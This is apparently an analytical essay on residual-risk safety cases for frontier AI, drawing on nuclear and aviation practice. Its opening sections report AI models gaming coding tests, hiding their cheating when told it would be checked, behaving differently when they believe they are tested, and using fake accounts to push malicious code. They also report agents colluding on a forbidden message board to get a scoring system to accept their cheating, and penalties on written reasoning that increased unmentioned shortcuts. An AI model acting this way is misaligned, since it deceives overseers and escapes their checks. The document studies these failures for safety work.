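Anthropic's reward-seeking version of Opus 4.8 shows that models can respond to tests in this way. According to thezvi, the researchers gave it coding tasks that it could not solve honestly. When they presented the tasks as a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less, and it often explained in its reasoning that this was the desired behaviour in such a test. Presenting the tasks this way made no significant difference to the model before its extra training. When the researchers told the reward-seeking version that they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide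 its cheating.

Evidence since 2025 has not settled whether models scheme less. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. These case studies show that such failures still happen, but not how often. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested.

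Believing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, where an attack would harm nobody. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions, so its stated belief that it was in a simulation does not fully explain what it did.

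A test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use would avoid the problem, but such tests are hard to build. thezvi sees some value in trial use inside the company under proper monitoring, because the model is then doing real work. But trial use exposes the company to whatever the tests missed, so it makes sense only where the model cannot do much damage.

### Google's misplaced penalty

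*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training mistake. Google meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, but accidentally penalised the reasoning that the model writes down as it works. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, which would have looked like a large improvement to anyone monitoring only the written reasoning. However, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, which such a monitor would have missed, rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

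Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. The developer wants to discourage shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to the reasoning. The model then takes 80 shortcuts and mentions 40. Shortcuts have fallen by a fifth, and unmentioned shortcuts have risen from 10 to 40, but anyone who monitored only the reasoning would think that shortcuts had fallen by more than half.

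The developer could remove the cause of the extra concealment by not applying such penalties to the written reasoning. But the model would still take shortcuts, and it already left some of those unmentioned before the penalties, so the example supports the optimists only in part. thezvi also warns that a company that trains on its monitoring results will teach its models to hide what the monitors look for. A developer can avoid this by keeping some monitoring results out of training, but some known faults will then go uncorrected for longer.

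### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings. The agents found a way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used an unsanctioned message board.

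Several ordinary design decisions helped make the break-in possible. Lorica (2026) points out in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that OpenAI had switched off the safety filters and that the network isolation was weaker than the test assumed. Nobody appears to have noticed the break-in for days. OpenAI could have isolated the agents better, monitored them more closely and stopped the test when they began to communicate, all without solving misalignment.

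Switching off the filters is easier to defend, because testers need to know what a model can do without them. But it removed one layer of protection, so the others needed to be stronger than usual. Someone planning the test could have foreseen that need without knowing what the agents would do.

These decisions explain how the agents reached Hugging Face better than they explain why the agents were willing to break in. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate what motives drove the behaviour in serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Without such an investigation, we cannot tell whether the agents' willingness came from a few badly designed training tasks or from something much harder to change.

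Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) similarly attributes the incidents at Anthropic and AISI to both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In Anthropic's tests, a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. AISI had connected Mythos 5 deliberately, as was then its standard practice, and the model still exceeded the limits of the exercise. Correcting the configuration error would therefore not have prevented the AISI incident, although AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

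### Why misalignment should not be treated like weather

For the company that trains a model, misalignment differs from weather in the ways that matter most to a safety case, because it starts inside the system and the company can change the training that produces it. Chance plays some part, since the same training method may produce somewhat different models. But once training ends, the weights are fixed, and the company's uncertainty about them comes mostly from not knowing how to interpret them.

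A company that treated misalignment like weather would accept how often it occurs and work only on withstanding it. It might go on grading its models' written reasoning, or record a break-in like the one at Hugging Face as bad luck. Even with real weather, airlines achieved a great deal by learning where microbursts form and how to avoid them. An AI developer can do more, because it can also change how often misalignment arises.

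This conclusion applies only to the company that trains the model. A customer such as RobotCorp cannot retrain the model and has to plan around its tendencies, but the supplier can retrain it and so should not use the same excuse.

The strongest argument for counting misalignment as residual risk is that a company deciding today whether to release a model cannot use the results of future research. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model has a dangerous hidden fault, the company should include that chance in its decision, even if a better test next year would show whether the fault exists. Leaving it out because it is "reducible" would treat the fault as already removed.

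This reply is right, but the risk from misalignment still differs from the risk from weather. Suppose storms cause an average of ten accidents a year across a fleet, while a hidden fault has a one in 100 chance of existing and would cause 1,000 accidents a year if it did. The expected number of accidents is ten a year in both cases. Storms will cause roughly ten accidents in most years, so the operator can plan for them and soon notice if the estimate is wrong. The hidden fault will cause either no accidents or 1,000 every year, because either every copy of the model has it or none does. Years without such accidents would make the fault less likely, unless it appears only in conditions that have yet to arise.

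The pessimists are therefore right to distrust a precise probability, but a developer can still limit the harm without one. Lorica argues that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger one in a tightly restricted system. If the bank caps an agent's spending at £500 a day, the direct losses from that spending cannot exceed the cap, whatever the agent's goals are. This works only if the agent cannot alter whatever enforces the cap, and the break-in shows that developers can be wrong about that. They can at least test a spending cap directly, which they cannot yet do with a model's goals.

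A safety case should therefore count misalignment among the risks that remain at release, but treat it as a fault the developer is still trying to fix. The developer should state which causes it has investigated, what it has changed and which further work it has postponed. If the estimated risk is the same at the next release, a reviewer can then ask whether the developer tried and failed to reduce it or came to accept it.

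## How much residual risk is acceptable, and who decides?

A reviewer needs a limit to judge whether a residual risk is acceptable. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, publishes numerical limits that developed from public inquiries. Most frontier AI companies set their own limits, usually by describing what a model can do, and do not state what probability of disaster they would accept.

### The British bands

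ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) divides risks into three bands. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable unless circumstances are exceptional. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and ONR does not usually press for further reductions. A risk between the two is tolerable, which means people will live with it for some benefit, provided somebody controls it properly and reduces it further when they can.

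The figures apply only to one person's annual risk of death from accidents at a nuclear site that expose people to radiation. Radiation from normal operation has its own targets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* gives the same figures "per plant-year", but ONR counts accidents at the whole site, which may contain several plants. According to ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), the figures are guidance for inspectors, not legal limits, and operators may use other methods.

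The bands also leave out deliberate attacks. ONR considers numerical estimates unsuitable for an intelligent adversary who plans ahead, so it judges security by the current threat, the attractiveness of the target and the possible consequences. An AI developer who applied the bands to hostile users would be using them for a purpose that ONR does not use them for.

A limit on each person's risk does not limit the total number of deaths. If each person faces a yearly risk of 1 in a million, we should expect one death a year among a million people, but 1,000 among a billion users of an AI service. ONR therefore has a separate target for accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The yearly probability is unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 10 million. Buhl and colleagues used 1 in 10 million in their sketch of an AI safety case,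 but for events that kill 1,000 or more people.

These numbers grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. After the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk, which it did in 1988. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach beyond nuclear power, after a consultation that drew more than 150 responses. But HSE (1992) had accepted that the same limits need not suit every industry, so anyone who applies these limits to AI has to explain why they fit.

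### Gross disproportion

British law requires operators who meet the limit to keep reducing risks in every band, even the lowest, as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP). In 1949 the Court of Appeal described this as weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The operator may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk the measure would remove.

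The ALARP test deliberately favours safety, so it can require a measure that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject for costing more than it is worth. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views for pipeline operators, compares the ratio of a measure's cost to its benefit with a "disproportion factor" greater than 1. No court has fixed this factor. ONR starts from evidence given to the Sizewell B inquiry, which suggested a factor of 10 for high risks.

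In this invented example, a chemical plant has a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all 50 staff. Either a relief valve or a new control system would halve that chance, preventing an average of 0.00125 deaths a year. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £2,500 a year.

| | Relief valve | New control system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | £15,000 | £40,000 |
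| Benefit per year | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Cost divided by benefit | 6 | 16 |
| Ordinary cost-benefit analysis | Reject | Reject |
| ALARP with a factor of 10 | Fit it | May refuse it |

The answer depends on the estimates. If the explosion were three times as likely, the control system's ratio would fall to about 5, and the operator could no longer refuse the system because of its cost. HSE therefore wants operators to test how sensitive the result is to their assumptions, especially when they use the calculation to argue against a safety measure.

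Many decisions don't need this calculation. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the example of spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees, which is plainly disproportionate. In the great majority of cases, HSE relies on established good practice. ONR also expects operators to start from good practice, including measures that similar facilities have adopted, and then to ask what more they could do. It does not let operators refuse a measure solely because they cannot afford it.

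AI has less established practice to draw on, but it has some. In the FAR.AI comparison described earlier, jailbreaks were far cheaper to find for xAI's model than for Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Under ALARP, xAI would have to adopt safeguards like theirs or show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

### Capability thresholds

Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards or stop. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is reached when a model can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

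Thresholds have a practical advantage, because a developer can test a model's abilities before release but cannot observe how often people will misuse it. But they are only a proxy for risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that they often don't account for outside conditions. If ten times as many criminals used a model for cyberattacks, the expected harm could grow tenfold, but the model would be no closer to its threshold.

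Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, checked whether companies state how much risk they will accept. They scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. The median overall score was 18 per cent, with Anthropic highest at 34 and Cohere lowest at 8. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance.

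Most of the companies describe the outcomes they want to avoid. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither gives a probability. Stelling and colleagues found no company that combined probability and severity in its risk tolerance, and none that set a measurable target for safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 per cent.

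Stelling and colleagues assessed only what the frameworks commit companies to do, so a low score does not prove that a company is careless. They also scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped one of the 12 companies write its framework. The missing probabilities still matter, because if a company states no tolerance, outsiders can infer it only from the safeguards the company chooses, and cannot tell whether it has become more permissive.

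*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, published in April 2026, also found that acceptance criteria usually take the form of capability thresholds, which companies apply in different ways. Some treat a threshold as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a reason to add safeguards. Criteria for accepting the combined risk from a model are often missing or only implied. A company might therefore accept the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control one at a time without asking whether the total is acceptable.

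### Marginal risk

Many developers also assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline. The baseline may be the world before the model's release, what people can do without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. This comparison makes sense for judging what a release would change. If a library book already explains a procedure clearly, a model that repeats the explanation adds little danger.

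When developers measure a new model's risk against the riskiest model already available, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose that the riskiest model on the market has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and three developers each allow themselves to release a model up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one available. The first developer's model is 10 per cent riskier than the original, the second's is 21 per cent riskier, and the third's is 33 per cent riskier. After 25 such releases, the newest model is nearly 11 times as risky as the original, with a yearly chance of about 1 in 920, even though every developer has kept to its rule. If the older models remain in use, the total risk is higher still.

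The total risk can be too high even when every developer truthfully reports a marginal risk of zero. If five models are equally dangerous, withdrawing one changes nothing because attackers can switch to another, but withdrawing all five would remove the help attackers get from them. Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who summarised the Hugging Face investigation, would count the full risk against each company in such a case, just as we would hold each of three people responsible if they all shot the same victim at once.

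Several frameworks allow developers to consider a model's risk relative to what is already possible without it. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Google DeepMind added a provision on marginal risk relative to competitors in the third version of its framework.

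Such clauses lower what a company expects of itself when a competitor has worse safeguards, whereas under ALARP a regulator expects more of every company once one of them has a better safeguard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reasonably argues for the clauses on the grounds that a fixed limit could put a careful company at a disadvantage while less careful ones carry on, and the public might be no safer. But that is a reason for a limit that binds every company.

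European transport regulation uses a principle under which a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art, so there is no 10 per cent allowance to accumulate. AI developers could get a similar effect by fixing the baseline at a stated date and capping the total risk.

### What the law now asks for

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation, although Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The company writes the promises that the state enforces, so it has a reason to keep them vague. For example, the promise "We will not release a model with a jailbreak success rate above 1 per cent" is much easier to break than the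 statement "we may consider further safeguards".

The European Union goes further on acceptance criteria. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signatories have to apply risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin. The margin should allow for a model improving after its assessment, tests that miss some of its abilities, and people bypassing the safeguards. For example, a developer that accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 and thinks its tests could understate the risk fivefold would need a measured risk below 1 in 50,000.

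*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies' thresholds often lack such a margin. The Code also lets developers express risk estimates in words such as "moderate" instead of probabilities. Neither the Code nor SB 53, as these two reviews describe them, sets a common limit like ONR's.

### When the possible loss is everything

Greenblatt has suggested an illustrative ceiling of 0.25 per cent on the chance that, over a company's whole lifetime, its AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future. Greenblatt chose this figure as roughly the level at which typical moral views would allow a company under no outside pressure to proceed without delaying to reduce the risk further, and has some sympathy for a higher figure, such as 1 per cent.

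A limit of 0.25 per cent is generous compared with the nuclear targets. Spread evenly over 25 years, it is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the level at which ONR considers an accident with 100 deaths unacceptable. Greenblatt guesses that such a catastrophe would kill a little under half of humanity on average. With eight billion people alive, a 0.25 per cent chance of that amounts to nearly ten million expected deaths. The limit also applies to a single company, whereas Greenblatt would prefer one limit of about 0.25 per cent for the whole industry.

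Even so, Greenblatt doubts that companies will meet it. If within four years they build AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work, Greenblatt puts the chance that they can make a convincing safety case at this level below 20 per cent. The obstacles include protecting the model from theft by the most capable governments and ruling out scheming with enough confidence. Even if tests, experiments and the model's design were all encouraging, Greenblatt might put the chance of scheming at about 3 per cent, and the developer would need further evidence to cut the risk to about 0.25 per cent.

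Greenblatt also doesn't expect companies to stop when they miss the target, because a pause of several years would ruin them commercially. Greenblatt thinks a relatively responsible company may do more good by continuing, since it could use its own models to reduce the danger from others. That could be true of one company, but Greenblatt expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way. These are one researcher's judgements, and a different starting estimate of the risk of scheming would change them considerably.

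ALARP is little help when the possible loss is human extinction. At £2 million a life, eight billion lives are worth £16,000 trillion, so a measure that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth £16 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, a company might have to spend £160 billion on it. If we also count future generations, the loss has no clear upper limit, and almost any measure that might help becomes compulsory, however expensive.

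The calculation is also sensitive to a probability that nobody can measure. If the measure reduces the chance by one in a billion instead, the required spending falls from £160 billion to £160 million. A company could justify almost any decision by choosing its estimate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to decisions with high stakes and high uncertainty.

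A ceiling avoids part of this problem because it does not require anyone to put a price on extinction. The company may not proceed, whatever the benefits, unless it shows that the probability of extinction is below the ceiling. ALARP can then govern cheaper improvements below the ceiling. The company still has to estimate the probability, but doubt about the estimate now counts against going ahead.

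### Who should set the limit

At present, the developer usually decides how much residual risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework makes the company's leadership responsible for accepting residual risks. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every company a score of zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on its risk tolerance.

The case against this arrangement is that the company receives the profits while other people bear most of the harm. Somebody who has never used a model can still die in an epidemic that it helped a terrorist start. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so even a careful calculation of its own interests leaves out most of the harm from a catastrophe. The same argument applies to letting an airline choose its own acceptable crash rate. In US aviation, the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures.

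Handing the decision to the people exposed is difficult. Nobody can ask billions of them individually, they would disagree, and many could not judge a developer's evidence. They would also lose the benefits of any model that an overcautious limit kept off the market. But the British nuclear limits did not require everyone's consent. Witnesses argued about the risks at public inquiries, a regulator proposed and revised limits, and operators had to show that their plants met them. Proposals for AI include panels that represent several affected groups.

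This division of work suits AI because a developer knows more than anyone else about the technical question of whether its model is below the limit, but has no special authority on how much danger people should have to live with, which is a question of values. A national regulator could not fully represent everyone exposed, however, since a model released in California can harm people in Kenya, who have no vote in the United States.

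### Should external hazards have a more lenient limit?

Suppose one model harms people because of a flaw in its training and another harms the same number because criminals misused it. Many people would blame the second model's developer less, because the criminals chose to do harm and the developer could not stop them from trying. On this argument from responsibility, a safety case should allow more risk from external hazards than from internal faults.

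British practice gives the argument some support. When ONR judges whether an operator has reduced a risk far enough, it considers only factors within the operator's control. It also accepts that an old plant may satisfy ALARP at a higher risk than a new one, because some improvements are impractical on older plants. A developer that can do little about a hazard may likewise be left with more risk after taking every reasonable measure.

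The fact that a hazard is external gives the people it harms no reason to accept a higher risk. A death at a nuclear plant is the same harm whether a flood or a faulty valve caused it. ONR's targets cover "accidents at the site" and make no exception for those that begin with an earthquake. AI companies also choose their exposure to external hazards. Even when hostile users are certain to arrive, a company decides whether to connect its agent to strangers' emails or offer its model to anonymous users, and it earns money by doing so.

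A separate limit would also give developers a reason to move the system boundary. Suppose regulators allowed ten times as much risk from external hazards as from internal ones. RobotCorp, the company in the earlier example that builds on Google's model, could classify that model's flaws as external hazards. The permitted risk from those flaws would rise tenfold, although the product and the danger to its users had not changed.

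Responsibility is a better basis for assigning blame and duties than for deciding how much danger the public should face. A developer that took every reasonable precaution against criminals deserves less blame than one that ignored a known flaw, and ALARP already takes account of what each could have done. Neither fact entitles the developer to expose people to more risk in total. A single ceiling on total risk can cover both kinds of hazard and still allow more risk from those that are hardest to reduce, as long as the developer accepts less from the rest.

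## How is a residual-risk budget worked out?

To work out how safe each part of a system has to be, engineers divide the ceiling on total risk among the hazards, so that each hazard has its own limit. This division is called a risk budget.

Aircraft and nuclear engineers set a numerical limit on how often the aircraft's or plant's own systems may fail dangerously. They treat outside hazards such as birds and floods separately, usually by choosing a severe condition and designing the aircraft or plant to survive it.

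### One in a billion

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers of large aircraft, calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each one should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. For hazardous conditions, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is about once in ten million flight hours.

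The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a budget that British regulators drew up for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave the systems a limit of one per ten million flight hours. Adding up the probabilities of every possible failure to check them against this limit was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one in a billion per flight hour.

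All three inputs were round numbers. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times what the regulators intended. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have had acceptable safety records, but it does not rely on the figure alone. A manufacturer that calculates one in a billion has not met the requirement if experience shows that the failure can occur. The FAA also requires, with narrow exceptions, that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

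A limit per flight hour, like a limit per demand, allows more accidents as traffic grows. AI services can grow much faster than airlines, so a developer has to decide whether its limit applies to each use or to each year.

### The eight-pound bird

The FAA treats birds, gusts, ice and lightning as "external events", and its rules for the aircraft's structure make no allowance for how rarely these events occur. The rules on bird strikes and lightning, for example, contain no probabilities. *Bird strike damage* (1970), from the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires the tail to survive hitting an eight-pound (3.6-kilogram) bird at the aircraft's design cruising speed. The FAA's *Lightning protection* (1970) requires manufacturers to protect the aircraft against catastrophic effects of lightning.

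Manufacturers need probabilities to calculate how often bad weather will coincide with a system failure. The FAA usually expects them to assume a probability of 1 for conditions the aircraft is designed to meet, such as ordinary icing. It allows them to assume 1 in 100 flight hours for icing with unusually large drops, and 1 in 100,000 for the strongest gusts in the design rules. If there is no accepted figure, the manufacturer must justify any probability below 1.

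Some fixed conditions are chosen to meet a target rate. The FAA says its tests with medium-sized birds aim to keep power loss in more than one engine to one in 100 million flights. The FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Engine Bird Ingestion* (2007) explains how the agency used records of more than 325 million flights over 30 years to choose a test for larger birds that fly in flocks. In this test, the manufacturer fires a bird into a running engine at 200 knots. The engine must then keep running for 20 minutes, mostly at half its take-off thrust or more.

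The NTSB objected that flocking birds can weigh more than the eight pounds assumed in the rule, and wanted engines tested against the worst case. The FAA replied that the worst combination of bird, speed and thrust was hard to predict and beyond what current engines could survive. The agency had aimed for a low rate of catastrophes across the world's fleet, so it knowingly chose a test that did not cover some strikes.

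After both engines failed on US Airways Flight 1549, manufacturers and regulators checked whether they had underestimated the hazard from large flocking birds. The rate at which these birds entered more than one engine at once was not significantly higher than the rule had assumed, according to the US aerospace manufacturers' association (AIA, 2025).

The test for medium-sized birds had a different problem. Manufacturers ran it at full take-off thrust, when the fan spins fast and throws most of the bird outwards, away from the engine's core. During the climb, the fan turns more slowly and the aircraft flies faster, so more of the bird reaches the core. Flight 1549's engines suffered their major damage there. The FAA's *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023) added a test at climbing speed, 14 years after the accident. A developer can therefore estimate the demand rate correctly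 and still test under the wrong conditions.

The FAA excludes sabotage from its definition of an external event, and ONR similarly excludes deliberate attacks from its numerical limits. An AI developer can still adopt the practice of designing for a stated condition.

### Fukushima

Nuclear regulators also use fixed design conditions, and some specify how rare the condition should be. Britain's ONR expects a plant to withstand natural events so severe that, on a cautious estimate, they occur only once in 10,000 years. A plant that operates for 60 years has about a 0.6 per cent chance of experiencing a more severe event. ONR therefore asks operators to check for "cliff edges", where an event slightly beyond the design condition would have much worse consequences.

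Nobody has 10,000 years of measurements, so engineers have to extrapolate from much shorter records. In the 1960s, the designers of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached on that coast in 1960, and did not attempt a 10,000-year estimate. The plant's owner, TEPCO, raised the design height to 5.7 metres in 2002 and later to 6.1.

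On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high followed. The buildings of four of its six reactors stood only 10 metres above the sea. The flood disabled nearly all the backup generators, and three reactors melted down. Having several generators did not help much because most were where the same flood could reach them.

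In 2002, a Japanese government panel concluded that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could happen anywhere along the offshore trench, including the part near Fukushima. In 2008, TEPCO used this conclusion in a trial calculation, which gave a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres at the site. TEPCO asked for further study and did not build defences against a tsunami of that size. Geologists had also found sand that a huge tsunami had carried far inland in 869. The uncertainty was therefore largely epistemic, and TEPCO had the means to reduce it.

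The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and was hit by a tsunami about 13 metres high, but it shut down safely. Its builders had put it nearly 15 metres above the sea. Neither plant's operator could prevent a tsunami, but Fukushima Daiichi's operator had left its plant far more vulnerable to one.

If a flood that engineers expect once in 10,000 years comes once in 1,000, the risk from it is ten times what they calculated.

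Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine fixed guarantees with probabilities. They want AI developers to do the same, but acknowledge that fixed guarantees are hard to give for models that nobody fully understands.

### A budget for an AI agent

In this invented example, a company runs an agent that reads customers' emails and acts on them. The agent handles 10 million sessions a year, and hostile content reaches one session in 10,000, or 1,000 sessions a year. The agent acts on the hostile content in 1 per cent of those sessions, or ten times a year, and 5 per cent of those actions do serious harm. The company should expect 0.5 serious harms a year from outside attacks, or one every two years.

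Internal faults, such as misunderstanding an ordinary request, cause another two serious harms a year. The total is 2.5, and the company has accepted a limit of 0.3.

The company has to reduce the harm from attacks as well as from internal faults. Internal faults cause four-fifths of the harm, but even if the company removed all of them, attacks would still cause 0.5 harms a year, which is over the limit.

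Suppose the company restricts the agent's permissions, so that a hijacked agent can no longer delete files or send money without approval. Then only 1 per cent of the actions that attackers trigger do serious harm, which reduces the external part to 0.1. That leaves 0.2 for internal faults, so the company has to cut these tenfold.

| Serious harms per year | At the start | All internal faults removed | Permissions cut, internal faults cut tenfold | Attackers then triple their attempts |
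|---|---|---|---|---|
| From outside attacks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| From internal faults | 2.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Within the limit of 0.3? | No | No | Yes, just | No |

If attackers then triple their attempts, the external part alone takes up the whole limit. The company would be over budget without changing its product.

The calculation assumes that the new permissions do not reduce harm from internal faults, which is probably too pessimistic. An agent that can't delete files without approval can't delete them by mistake either. If the restrictions also cut the harm from internal faults fivefold, that harm would fall from 2 to 0.4 a year, and the company would then only have to halve it.

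The company should first work out its external floor, the lowest level of harm from outside hazards that it can practicably reach. In this example, the floor is 0.1. If it were 0.4, no amount of work on internal faults would bring the total below 0.3, and the company would have to handle fewer sessions, offer a more limited product or not launch. If the company started with internal faults instead, it could spend a year on them before discovering this.

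Although the company calculates the floor first, it should spend each month on whatever work removes the most harm. Suppose restricting the permissions takes one month and each month's work on internal faults halves them. The first month on internal faults removes 1.0 harms a year, the second 0.5 and the third 0.25. Restricting the permissions removes 0.4, so the company should do that after two months on internal faults and then return to internal faults. After five months the total is about 0.23 harms a year. If the company worked only on internal faults, the total would never fall below 0.5.

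At 0.23, the company has a reserve of about 0.07, which it needs because its list of hazards is almost certainly incomplete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Nobody can calculate the right reserve for unforeseen hazards, but past surprises give some guidance. If a quarter of last year's serious incidents were of kinds missing from the list, a reserve of a few per cent would be hard to defend.

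The reserve would not cover a tripling of attacks, which would add 0.2 serious harms a year. Reserving that much for attacks alone would use up two-thirds of the limit of 0.3. The company could instead count hostile encounters, of which it expects about 19 a week. If the count rose to 40 and stayed there, the company could require human approval for more actions until it had improved its defences. Counting serious harms would reveal a rise in attacks much more slowly, because even at 0.5 serious harms a year, the chance of a year with none is about 61 per cent, compared with 74 per cent at the limit.

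### What a clean test result is worth

The budget depends on rates that have to be measured. If a developer tests an agent 300 times and it never fails, its true failure rate could still be above zero. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 74 per cent chance of passing 300 trials in a row.

If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, and for small *p* the answer is close to

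*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, if an agent completes a set of trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 per cent, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have passed all 300 less than 5 per cent of the time. Supporting a rate of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. The upper bound of 2.3 per cent given earlier for attacks on Claude Opus 5 is 3 divided by 129, the number of scenarios.

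One failure raises the bound from 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the developer would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to support a bound of 1 per cent. A developer that reran the test until it got 300 trials without a failure, and reported only that set, would be misusing the rule.

The company in the example could not test its whole budget this way. A limit of 0.3 harms in 10 million sessions is three in 100 million, so the company would need 100 million sessions without a harm, or ten years of normal use. Aviation has the same problem on a larger scale. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, 100 aircraft would have to fly day and night for more than 3,400 years without a failure. This is why the FAA also looks at the design itself, and generally considers a calculation alone insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable.

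Splitting the risk into steps makes testing more practical. The company can measure how often its agent acts on hostile content, then separately give the agent harmful instructions and measure how often the permissions fail to prevent serious harm. If each rate is 1 per cent, multiplying them gives a combined rate of one in 10,000. Supporting that figure by testing the whole sequence at once would require 30,000 trials without a failure, far more than the separate tests need. But the company can multiply the two rates only if attacks that get through the first defence are no more likely than others to get through the second.

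The rule of three requires independent trials that resemble the conditions the system will be used in. Attacks often meet neither requirement. Touzet and colleagues give the example of attackers trying to get past an AI phishing detector, who use what they learn from 100 failed attempts to design the 101st. A risk model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

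Suppose each of an attacker's attempts at first has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. If that chance stays the same, 150 attempts have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one success. But if the attacker learns enough from the first 100 attempts to raise the chance to 1 in 10, the next 50 are more than 99 per cent likely to include at least one success.

The developer's own tests may not be independent either, because many of them may repeat the same attack in different words. If the system passes those tests, the result supports a claim only about that attack.

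### Safeguards that fail together

The agent in the example acts on 1 per cent of hostile content. Suppose the company calculated this figure from two safeguards, a filter that misses one attack in ten and a model that acts on one in ten of the attacks that reach it. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 per cent, but this is valid only if the safeguards fail independently.

Now suppose that 3 per cent of attacks use a trick that defeats both safeguards, perhaps because the company trained the filter and the model on the same examples. Each safeguard still fails against 10 per cent of attacks when tested on its own, but both now fail against about 3.5 per cent: the 3 per cent that use the trick and about 0.5 per cent that beat both without it. The external part of the budget rises from 0.1 to 0.35 harms a year, which exceeds the whole limit.

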